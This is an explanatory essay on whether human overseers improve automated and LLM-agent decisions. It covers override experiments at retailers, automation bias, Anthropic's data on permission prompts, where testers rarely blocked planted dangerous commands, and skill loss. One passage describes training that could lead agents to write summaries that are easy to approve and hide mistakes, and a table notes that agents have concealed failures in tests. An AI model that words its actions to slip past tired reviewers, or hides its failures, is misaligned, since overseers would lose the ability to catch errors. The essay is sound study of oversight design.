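Asking a clerk to approve an agent's payments helps only if her decisions are better than the agent's, since she might block a correct payment as well as stop a fraudulent one. Several companies have data on what happened when their staff overruled software, and a few have run experiments on it. The staff were doing their usual jobs, unlike the online participants in many delegation experiments. Their overrides helped in some situations and did harm in others.

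### How often an override has to be right

Suppose a system makes 100 yes-or-no decisions and gets 10 of them wrong. A manager overrides 20. Eight of her overrides correct an error, and the other 12 turn a correct decision into a wrong one. The number of errors is now

10 − 8 + 12 = 14

She has made things worse, even though she caught eight of the ten errors.

When there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one, and overriding a right one always gives the wrong one. If *N* overrides include *F* fixes, they also include *N* − *F* spoiled decisions. Errors therefore fall only if

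*F* > *N* − *F*, or *F* > *N* ÷ 2

More than half of the overrides have to be right, and only 40% of the manager's were.

A score of 40% still takes some skill, since only about two of 20 decisions picked at random would have been errors. But because the system is usually right, even a good reason for suspicion is often a false alarm. Before she looks at a case, the odds that the system is wrong are 1 to 9. To make an override worthwhile, she needs evidence that is more than nine times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. She overrode 80% of the wrong decisions and 13.3% of the right ones, so she was only six times as likely to override a wrong decision as a right one.

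An expert needs stronger evidence to improve on more accurate software. If the system were wrong 1% of the time, for example, she would need evidence more than 99 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right.

### What merchants and planners knew

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A program recommended which products to remove from which stores, and merchants could keep them. For each product in the test, the retailer followed the program in about 15% of the stores, chosen at random, and the merchant in the rest.

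The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, though they increased it for products in the growth stage of their life cycle and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that a newer part has little sales history for a program to learn from, while a merchant may already know that more garages are asking for it. The merchant has less to add when a part has sold for years, because the program can learn from those sales.

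Overrides also varied in quality at Zalando, a large online fashion retailer. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments there. An algorithm sets the discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow trends in one part of the product range, can override it with a lower price. Their discount has to be the same in every country, so, unlike the algorithm, they can't adjust for local differences in demand.

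Zalando could estimate in advance how each override would affect a product's profit margin. The first experiment covered about 33,000 products whose overrides ranked in the bottom half by this estimate. Blocking a random selection of those overrides raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage is so large partly because some of the products would otherwise have made a loss.

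The second experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides regardless of quality. Among products that managers had tried to reprice, blocking cut revenue by 38% and had no significant effect on profit. But blocking the overrides ranked in the top half for quality reduced profit, so the managers had been right to make them. Each experiment lasted about two weeks, too short to show whether Zalando later had to discount the unsold clothes more heavily.

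Software could predict which overrides would be good, yet it didn't choose those prices itself. Huelden and colleagues attribute this to the pricing algorithm's safety limits, such as a maximum price change per week, which managers can exceed. Some of the managers' value may therefore have come from their authority to make exceptions, as well as from their knowledge of fashion. A clerk who approves a payment above the invoice agent's limit also contributes through this kind of authority.

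Research on forecasting shows in more detail which overrides help. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies. A program made each forecast, and planners could adjust it for exceptional circumstances, such as a sales promotion. In three of the companies, adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic.

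*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the study, reports how often planners moved a forecast in the right direction. "Smaller" adjustments are those below the median for their kind, and "larger" ones are those above it.

| Adjustments in the right direction | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Three manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
| Three manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
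| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

Every type of adjustment except the retailer's smaller upward ones went in the right direction more than half the time. But an adjustment in the right direction improves the forecast only if it is less than twice the program's error. Suppose the program forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120. A planner who raises the forecast to 130 halves the error, while one who raises it to 150 increases it from 20 to 30.

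The retailer's planners often made adjustments that were too large. Their upward adjustments doubled the median error, from 21.2% to 43.2%, while the median error for their downward adjustments fell from 25.0% to 20.9%.

Fildes and colleagues take the size of an adjustment as a sign of how reliable the planner thought the information behind it was. This is plausible, since a planner who knows that a supermarket has cancelled a promotion will cut the forecast sharply, while one with only a vague feeling will change it only slightly. The food manufacturer's planners adjusted 92% of their forecasts, and it is hard to believe that circumstances were exceptional that often.

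In these companies, small adjustments were the ones that often made forecasts worse, which complicates the idea of winning people over by letting them adjust a model slightly.

### When experts overrule good advice

Having extra information doesn't guarantee good overrides. Recruiters interview applicants and read their CVs, so they should know things that a test score leaves out. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call centre work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but didn't require them to follow it.

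The test provided useful information. After firms introduced it, new hires stayed about 25% longer, which matters in jobs where the median worker left after 99 days.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a recruiter hired someone while passing over an applicant with a better rating. On average, recruiters made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Recruiters who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, though they should have hired better workers if they made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed. Among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher had hires who stayed about 6% less time. Where firms measured output per hour, there was no sign that higher productivity made up for the shorter stays.

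The recruiters chose how often to overrule the test, so other differences between them may have contributed to these figures. The data also didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been applicants hired only after a better-rated one turned down an offer.

A second comparison, which is closer to a test of individual decisions, uses applicants whom recruiters passed over but who were hired in a later month. Compared with the red applicants hired ahead of them, green applicants stayed about 14% longer and yellow applicants about 12% longer. When recruiters had picked a yellow applicant over a green one, the difference was only 4% and quite uncertain. Overruling the test to hire someone with the worst rating therefore looks like a mistake on average, but choosing a yellow applicant over a green one may have done little harm.

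Recruiters may still have learned something useful in interviews. But a person who is free to act on private information is also free to act on a bias or a mistaken belief, and an employer can't easily tell which it was. Hoffman and colleagues add that managers' judgment may be more useful in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

Managers can also overrule software that has the same goal as they do. The fashion retailer Zara gave its country managers a program that recommended prices for end-of-season sales. The program maximised revenue, and the managers' incentive pay was proportional to revenue. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the program raised clearance revenue by 5.8%.

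*Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that managers often ignored the recommendations of Zara's pricing program after the company introduced it more widely. In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed 61.0% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46.4% in franchise countries. Managers who overrode the program commonly cut prices it had recommended leaving alone.

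The managers seem to have kept to an old rule of thumb, cutting a price if the stock would otherwise not sell out before the end of the sales. They were more likely to deviate from the program when stock was selling slowly. Managers can see unsold clothes but not the revenue lost by cutting a price too early. Zara first added a revenue measure to the program's screen, which had no significant effect. When it also added a reference point to make the measure easier to interpret, franchise managers followed the recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often.

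Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied why managers deviated but did not calculate what each deviation earned or lost, so some deviations may have been good decisions. Their explanation is still a useful warning for anyone designing an overseer's screen. If the clerk can see how many invoices are overdue but not how many payments were wrong, she will see more reason to release a doubtful payment than to hold it.

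### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

Companies rarely measure how well their staff would do without software, but laboratory experiments can. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is Cohen's *d* corrected for small samples.

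On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The results differed greatly between types of experiment.

| Experiments in which | Average *g*, compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| people decided between fixed options | −0.27 |
| people created something, such as a text or an image | 0.19 |
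| the AI alone did better than people alone | −0.54 |
| people alone did better than the AI alone | 0.46 |

The figure for creating rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, but it is significantly higher than the figure for deciding. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that this is because creative work includes routine parts that the AI can take over. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Much of what LLM agents do, such as writing code or drafting emails, is creating. But an overseer who approves or stops an agent's actions is deciding, so the figure for deciding probably applies better to her job.

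The last two rows matter even more. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which people detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may also be better at judging when the AI is wrong, an ability close to metaknowledge.

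This is bad news for overseers of capable agents, because as software gets better than its overseers at more tasks, more of the overseers' decisions will resemble the hotel reviews. The AI systems in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier.

A newer analysis gives more reason for hope. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people found out the correct answers. A typical study had 30 trials, with no practice or feedback, so participants had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

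With feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though either true effect could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so those that gave it may have differed in other ways. Still, it is reasonable to think that people can't learn when to overrule an AI if they never find out who was right.

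People's judgment can also be useful when they don't have the last word. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that groups combining doctors and AI systems were more accurate than either alone, because their errors differed and cancelled each other out. Combining separate judgments makes use of the software's answer, which an override discards. Judgments are harder to combine when an agent takes actions, since a payment either goes out or doesn't, but a firm could send a large payment only if a clerk and the agent, judging independently, both approve it.

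### When one mistake costs far more than a needless stop

Counting errors makes sense when they all cost about the same, as they did in many of these experiments. An overseer's errors usually don't.

Take the earlier example again, but suppose the 100 decisions are payments that the invoice agent wants to make. Ten of them are wrong. The clerk stops 20, of which eight are wrong and 12 are correct. A wrong payment costs 20 times as much as needlessly stopping a correct one, and a justified stop costs nothing extra. If a needless stop costs 1 unit, the totals are

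without the clerk: 10 × 20 = 200

with the clerk: (2 × 20) + (12 × 1) = 52

The same 20 overrides that raised the number of errors from 10 to 14 have cut the cost by about three quarters.

To find the new break-even point, let *p* be the chance that a payment she stops is wrong. Stopping it is worthwhile if

*p* × 20 > (1 − *p*) × 1

which means that *p* must be greater than 1 ÷ 21, or about 4.8%. In general, if a wrong action costs *R* times as much as a needless stop, more than 1 in *R* + 1 stops must be right. When *R* is 1, this gives the original rule that more than half must be right.

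In this example, even stopping payments at random would help, because 10% of them are wrong. Stopping all 100 would cost 90, less than half the cost of letting them all through, so an agent with that record shouldn't pay anyone without a check. If the agent were wrong only 1% of the time, stopping everything would cost 99 and stopping nothing would cost 20, so the clerk would have to be selective again. But she would need evidence only about five times as likely to appear with a wrong payment as with a correct one, instead of the 99 times she would need if all errors counted equally.

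The lower threshold applies only to stopping an action. Suppose the agent has held a payment because the bank details look suspicious, and the clerk wants to release it. Releasing it saves 1 unit if the payment is genuine and loses 20 if it is not, so she should release it only if she is more than 95.2% sure it is genuine (20 ÷ 21). A firm could reasonably let her stop a payment on a hunch but require her to phone the supplier before releasing one the agent has held.

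A low threshold also means many needless stops. At the break-even point, the clerk would stop 20 correct payments for every wrong one. The calculation assumes that every stop has the same low cost, but a supplier whose payments are late every month may raise its prices or stop delivering. It also assumes that the clerk looks closely enough to notice anything suspicious, which may not be true when the agent is usually right.

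### Overriding an agent

Overriding an LLM agent should also help when the person knows something the agent doesn't, because the benefit depends on who has which information rather than on the type of software. If a warehouse colleague has told the clerk that half a delivery arrived broken, and the agent sees only the invoice and the order, she should stop the payment.

With an LLM agent, the clerk will less often have information that the software lacks. The retailer's program worked from data such as past sales, while an LLM agent can read contracts, complaints and years of correspondence. In a long dispute with a supplier, the agent may have read forty emails while the clerk has read only its summary. Her override would then replace a better-informed decision with a worse-informed one, unless she had noticed something plainly wrong in the summary.

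The clerk can also often tell the agent about a problem such as the broken delivery and let it work out what the firm owes, whereas a planner who heard about a cancelled promotion usually had to change the forecast by hand. Telling the agent could be better than overriding it if the agent also uses the information for the supplier's next invoice. It doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood its task or is following a fraudster's hidden instructions, because she should then stop the agent.

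The rule that more than half of overrides must be right applies to agents only when a wrong action and a needless stop cost about the same. This may be true when an agent files documents or labels incoming emails. For payments, deletions and messages to customers, the firm first has to estimate the ratio between the two costs. A rough estimate will often do, because the clerk's hit rate of 40% in the example is enough whenever a wrong action costs more than 1.5 times as much as a needless stop.

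Checking whether overrides improve decisions is much harder with some agents than it was for these companies, which made many similar decisions with measurable outcomes. The planners' forecasts could be compared with actual sales within weeks, and Zalando could block thousands of price changes at random to measure the effect. A firm with an invoice agent can phone the supplier about each payment the clerk stopped and record whether she was right. But it can't randomly let suspected frauds through for comparison, and it may not hear for months about wrong payments that she approved.

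An override in a single long task may be impossible to score. Suppose an agent has been negotiating with a supplier for four days when the clerk takes over and settles the dispute for €9,000. Nobody will know whether the agent would have settled for €7,000 or lost the supplier, and no second dispute will be similar enough to compare. The clerk will probably conclude that she was right to step in. Nobody has tested whether overrides improve on agents' decisions in work like this, and a firm can't easily find out from its own records alone.

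## Do people keep checking software that is usually right?

The clerk can stop a bad payment only if she notices it, and if the agent has made few mistakes for months, she may hardly look at its payments. Human-factors researchers call this automation bias, which means accepting software's output or actions without checking them enough to catch errors. A person may follow a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. A closely related term, complacency, means monitoring software too little because it seems reliable.

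### Why attention fades

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simple simulated aircraft on a PC. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

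After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. Tiredness alone can't explain this, because everyone worked in the same half-hour sessions. A more likely explanation is that people settled on a view of how reliable the routine was and stopped checking whether it was still true.

When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People became complacent when they also had to steer and manage fuel. The clerk who oversees the invoice agent also has other duties, as does a programmer who works on one part of a program while an agent changes another.

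These sessions lasted only 30 minutes, so having someone do nothing but watch might not solve the problem for longer periods. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited earlier vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

### Better software and less effort

Checking also brings less benefit when the software is reliable, even for someone who is fully alert. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses a mathematical model to show how better software could therefore lead to worse decisions. In the model, a person can either accept the software's suggestion or make an effort that guarantees the right decision. She makes the effort only if the chance of a mistake outweighs the effort of avoiding it.

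Suppose a worker gains 1 from each right decision and loses 0.1 to the effort of checking it. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, she checks everything and every decision is right. If an update reduces the error rate to 8%, she stops checking, because she averages 0.92 per decision without checking and 0.90 with it. She is slightly better off, but 8% of decisions are now wrong, so her employer, who bears the losses from mistakes but not the effort of checking, is worse off. If the software became perfect, the mistakes would disappear again.

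In this model, someone who underestimates the software does well because she keeps checking when others have stopped. This supports giving oversight to sceptics only if effort always produces the right decision, as the model assumes. The merchants and recruiters who overruled good software show that it often doesn't.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 job applications and judged whether each applicant's maths ability was above a certain level. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so every decision had a correct answer. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and practised with it, getting feedback on each decision. They then made 32 more decisions without feedback, for a bonus of up to $20. The table shows the results of those 32 decisions, adjusted for differences between the recruiters.

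| Help from AI | Seconds per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 72.3% |
| AI that was right about 75% of the time | 30.2 | 75.4% |
| AI that was right about 85% of the time | 18.8 | 74.4% |
| AI that was almost always right | 18.8 | 84.8% |

The clearest difference was that recruiters with the weakest AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than anyone else. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weakest AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, rather than the 85% AI making them work less. The number of clicks to open parts of an application hardly differed between groups. Recruiters accepted roughly 74% of the 85% AI's recommendations, compared with 53% of the weakest AI's.

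The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is much less convincing. The one-percentage-point difference in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did 0.21 points better, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time could have matched that accuracy by accepting every recommendation. Using their own judgment lowered their accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Collins concludes that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them attentive. He also notes that the recruiters' instructions described the better AI in warmer terms, so the wording may have affected their effort as much as the accuracy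 figures did. He expects the result for time and effort to hold up better than the result for accuracy.

The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people check software harder when they know it is weak, though it is poor evidence that the extra effort improves their decisions. Adjusting effort this way could be more harmful with an LLM agent, because one agent does many kinds of work. The invoice agent might match 99.5% of invoices correctly but be much worse at spotting a fraudulent change of bank details. If the clerk decides how carefully to check based on the agent's overall record, she will give the bank details no more attention than the matching.

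### Making the same mistakes as the software

Even a clerk who checks the agent's work may stop noticing what it has missed. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI doesn't. With AI advice, people became more accurate individually, but their answers became more alike and they contributed less of this knowledge.

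Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. A person working alone gets 70 right, including 14 of the 20 that the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, she gets 84 right, including only six of those 20. Her accuracy has risen by 14 percentage points, but she catches fewer than half as many of the AI's errors. A firm that measured only her accuracy would think the arrangement was working well.

This loss matters for oversight because an overseer's job is to catch the software's errors. It also makes adding overseers less useful. If eleven people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven copy an AI that is right 80% of the time, each person is more accurate, but the vote is right only 80% of the time. In the 2021 study's simulation, which used data from the experiments, groups with AI advice were far less effective than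 groups without it. A firm that requires two signatures on large payments has the same problem if both signers read the agent's explanation first.

"Losing" knowledge may be too strong, because someone who gives the AI's answer instead of her own hasn't necessarily forgotten hers. Fügener and colleagues found that personalising the AI's advice helped both individuals and groups, which suggests that much of the problem lies in how people receive the advice. The clerk is also receiving advice when an agent shows a proposed payment along with its reasons, so the finding should apply to such approvals too.

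Advice may also make people less willing to admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If the same happens to an overseer, she may approve a payment she would otherwise have asked a colleague about.

### What people do with permission prompts

People with approval fatigue can respond to permission prompts without reading them, so requiring a response does not necessarily prevent complacency. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts by default for many Claude Code users, and published data on how people review the prompts.

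Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Anthropic sees this as evidence that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, since plans arrive less often and describe the work in terms the user cares about. But plans may also be wrong more often, and users can reject a plan simply to ask for changes.

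Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others were almost as broad in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off. Some experienced users supervise the work in other ways, so these users weren't necessarily careless. But very broad rules also let through the rare command that the user would have wanted to stop.

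Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts in a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

Only 143 people, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well regardless of session length.

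Testers added little to the check because they rarely noticed what it had overlooked. They blocked only six of the 116 commands it missed, about 5%, while the check blocked 800 that testers approved. Using both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check alone.

### How far to trust these figures

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage their own projects, so they may have been less careful than at work. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment can't show whether people would improve after learning that they had missed one.

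The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared in a session. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were mostly people who approved everything quickly, some of the fall reflects differences between testers rather than an effect of the session.

The published results also don't include how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked in the experiment. This matters because software that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. Anthropic was testing its own product, which it had a commercial reason to present favourably. An independent replication would be valuable, particularly with less obvious dangers and with people working on their own code.

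These weaknesses make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often a typical programmer would catch a dangerous command, but they are less likely to explain the whole gap between 14% and 89%. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. This also suggests that the automated check works better than manual approval, although a model graded the sessions and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

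Despite its name, "approval fatigue" may come from learning as well as tiredness. Someone who began with no idea how often prompts are dangerous could reasonably conclude, after 50 safe ones, that the next has about a 1 in 52 chance of being dangerous. A break would make her less tired without changing that belief. Such beliefs seem to matter, because in the 1993 experiment, where sessions were equally long, people did better when the software's reliability kept changing.

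Overseers therefore become complacent about LLM agents too when they have other work to do and see few failures. Anthropic's experiment is direct evidence of this in one important case, when people approve individual commands.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing

If nearly every request is safe, a perfect reviewer will approve nearly every request, so the 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped paying attention.

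Suppose programmers receive 100,000 permission prompts, 200 of them for dangerous commands. The table is based on the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment and the assumption that nobody stops a safe command.

| Reviewer | Dangerous commands stopped | Dangerous commands let through | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 200 | 0 | 99.80% |
| Automated check (89%) | 178 | 22 | 99.82% |
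| Testers early in a session (17%) | 34 | 166 | 99.97% |
| Testers on average (13.6%) | 27 | 173 | 99.97% |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts (5%) | 10 | 190 | 99.99% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0 | 200 | 100.00% |

The approval rates of the perfect reviewer and the person who approves everything differ by only 0.2 percentage points, so a manager would have little chance of telling the two apart from these rates.

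An approval rate of 97% means that people rejected 3,000 of the 100,000 prompts. Those 3,000 might include all 200 dangerous commands or none of them. Someone who rejected 3% of prompts at random would stop about six of the 200. People also reject commands that are merely unhelpful, so a lower approval rate wouldn't show that they were catching more dangerous ones. The evidence of inattention comes from the planted commands, for which Anthropic knew the right answer.

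When permissions are broad, people stop a smaller share of dangerous commands than the catch rates suggest. If rules written earlier let half of the 200 dangerous commands run without a prompt, people see only the other 100. At the testers' average rate, they stop about 14 of those, or 7% of the original 200.

A person who receives the prompts can still reasonably choose not to read them. If reading one properly takes 20 seconds, reading all 100,000 would take about 556 hours, or nearly three hours for each dangerous command. That time is worth spending to prevent the destruction of a customer database, but not the overwriting of a temporary file. The person reading a single prompt notices the 20 seconds and has only a 0.2% chance of preventing anything.

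### What happens to the overseer's skill

Overseers can start paying attention again when something looks wrong, but this helps only if they can still recognize a mistake. Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation undermines this ability. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. The operator gets out of practice because she no longer does the job every day. Yet she has to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill than the ordinary work did.

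Operators of the most reliable systems may therefore need the most training, because their daily work gives them so little practice. Bainbridge also observed that the operators of her time had often learned by controlling the process by hand, which their successors would never have done.

The same could happen to the manufacturer. A clerk who spent ten years processing invoices may recognise that a regular supplier never writes so formally or asks for payment so early. For its first few years with the agent, the firm benefits from what she learned before. Her replacement, who has only supervised the agent, may not know what a normal invoice from that supplier looks like.

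An automated check can divide the work in a similar way. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business runs on). This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest reviews to people who may no longer read ordinary commands.

The best-known recent evidence of lost skill comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced AI for detecting polyps. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. They compared the three months before the clinics introduced AI with the three months after, when the doctors were using it for some patients but not others.

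Doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before the AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed about a fifth of the patients they would previously have identified.

This was an observational study, so other changes may have contributed. The clinics were considerably busier in the second period, with 1,382 colonoscopies including those that used AI, and busy doctors may examine patients less thoroughly. Three months also seems too short for doctors to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. They may instead have got used to waiting for the software to mark a polyp, a habit that could disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

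The result concerns what doctors do without the AI. Their lost skill would hardly matter to patients if the software were always available and always better than they were. But people who oversee agents need their skill for the cases the software gets wrong. The study therefore gives good reason to worry about them, though it doesn't measure how well they oversee agents.

### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

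Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to LLM agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to pursue her own goal while judging each request, following a long plan and anticipating what might go wrong. They say this demands more attention than people can sustain. Using the agent also gives people less practice in the thinking needed to judge its work.

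They then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train many language models on people's approval. Suppose an invoice agent can describe the same action as "Updated supplier record" or as "Changed bank account on the basis of an unverified email". A tired clerk will approve the action more readily after reading the first description. If developers reward approved actions, training could favour summaries that are easy to approve and make the agent's mistakes harder for the next overseer to notice, even if nobody intended this.

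The evidence for the steps in this argument varies a great deal.

| Step | Evidence from LLM agents |
|---|---|
| Overseers approve dangerous actions | Shown in Anthropic's experiment |
| Overseers use shortcuts instead of checking the work | Shown for some experienced programmers, who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said |
| Using agents for a long time weakens people's skills | Inferred from other kinds of software and from users' own accounts |
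| Weaker skills cause overseers to miss more errors | Inferred |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Inferred, and described by Mitchell and colleagues as a potential effect |
| Agents hide the failures that overseers are least likely to notice | Partly inferred: agents have concealed failures in tests, but this doesn't show that they predict what an overseer will miss |

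Mitchell and colleagues also cite early research in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. That result may reflect how hard people think while writing, but it does not show that a clerk becomes worse at spotting fraud.

Their summary also combines two problems that may need different solutions. Attention can fade within an hour, while losing a skill may take months or years. Most of the evidence on skill loss is about people who let software do their work, and overseeing software may not have the same effect. Someone who inspects an agent's payments in detail all day, and learns which ones were wrong, might become very good at it. The risk of losing skill seems greater for people who neither do the work nor examine it closely.

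To settle whether overseeing LLM agents destroys the skill that oversight requires, as Bainbridge's argument implies, researchers would have to follow overseers for months, test them regularly with planted errors, and compare them with people who kept doing some of the work themselves. Until then, the claim is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

### Will people adapt, or will better agents make this unimportant?

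Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan already under way. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to learn their weaknesses.

Anthropic's data suggest that people are adapting by approving almost everything and allowing more commands in advance. This is a good adaptation unless the commands they no longer read include the few dangerous ones. More experience won't necessarily help people tell whether they do, since someone who approves a dangerous command may never learn that it was dangerous.

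Others expect better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller records, to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree and recommend some tools of this kind. But a tired person may not read an explanation, and a wrong one can make her more confident in a bad decision. Better tools also can't help an overseer whose employer gives her too many actions to review or rewards her only for speed. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that people may dislike the features that stop them relying too much on software.

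The most far-reaching objection is that better alignment, meaning agents that more reliably do what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this, that safety rules require oversight now, and that training on human preferences can't be relied on to fix the problem if the people who supply those preferences aren't paying attention.

Their reply is fair, but it understates how much a safer agent could achieve. If better training reduced the number of dangerous commands among the 100,000 prompts from 200 to 20, a reviewer who caught only 5% of them would let 19 through. The automated check would let 22 through if there were still 200. If the remaining commands were no more harmful than the ones eliminated, the training would do as much good as replacing that reviewer with the check.

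The errors that remain after training might well be more harmful, however. Training could remove most of the clumsy deletions but miss the payments that a fraudster has made look routine. A clerk who had seen thousands of correct payments would have little reason to suspect one of these, and she might be the only person who could phone the supplier to check.

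## What did firms learn from automating their workflows?

For decades, firms have used software to bill customers, update records and pay suppliers, with controls that still work when someone's attention lapses. This software is a close precedent for the invoice agent because it acts on its own instead of advising a person.

### Two ways to automate office work

A workflow system passes each case between people and programs in a set sequence of steps. It might send an invoice to the warehouse to confirm delivery, then to a manager for approval, then to the payment program. Software developers usually build the system and connect it to the inner logic of the firm's other systems.

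Robotic process automation (RPA) is simpler. A script, usually called a robot or bot, logs in with a user name and password and operates other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. It can copy a figure from a spreadsheet into the accounts program and save it, without anyone having to rebuild either program.

*Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) describes how O2, a British mobile operator, compared robotic process automation (RPA) with a workflow system. Each took two or three weeks to automate a pair of simple tasks. But O2 expected RPA to pay for itself in ten months and the workflow system to take up to three years, because the workflow system needed developers. By 2015, a team of three had used RPA to automate about 35% of O2's back-office transactions. The team's first two members had learned to use it in about three months.

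### Which work suited a script

Lacity, Willcocks and Craig (2015), in *Robotic Process Automation*, studied a European energy company whose 300 robots handled about a million transactions a month. The robots were best suited to work with unambiguous rules, few exceptions, high and predictable volumes, and programs that rarely changed.

One company's billing system rejected implausible meter readings, such as one lower than the previous quarter's, and 25 to 30 employees corrected them by hand. The company gave software robots the readings that a rule could fix and left people the ones that needed judgment.

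A process also had to work properly before a firm automated it. In *Robotic Process Automation at Xchanging* (Willcocks, Lacity and Craig, 2015), the manager who led the automation project at an insurance services firm advises others to stabilise a process first.

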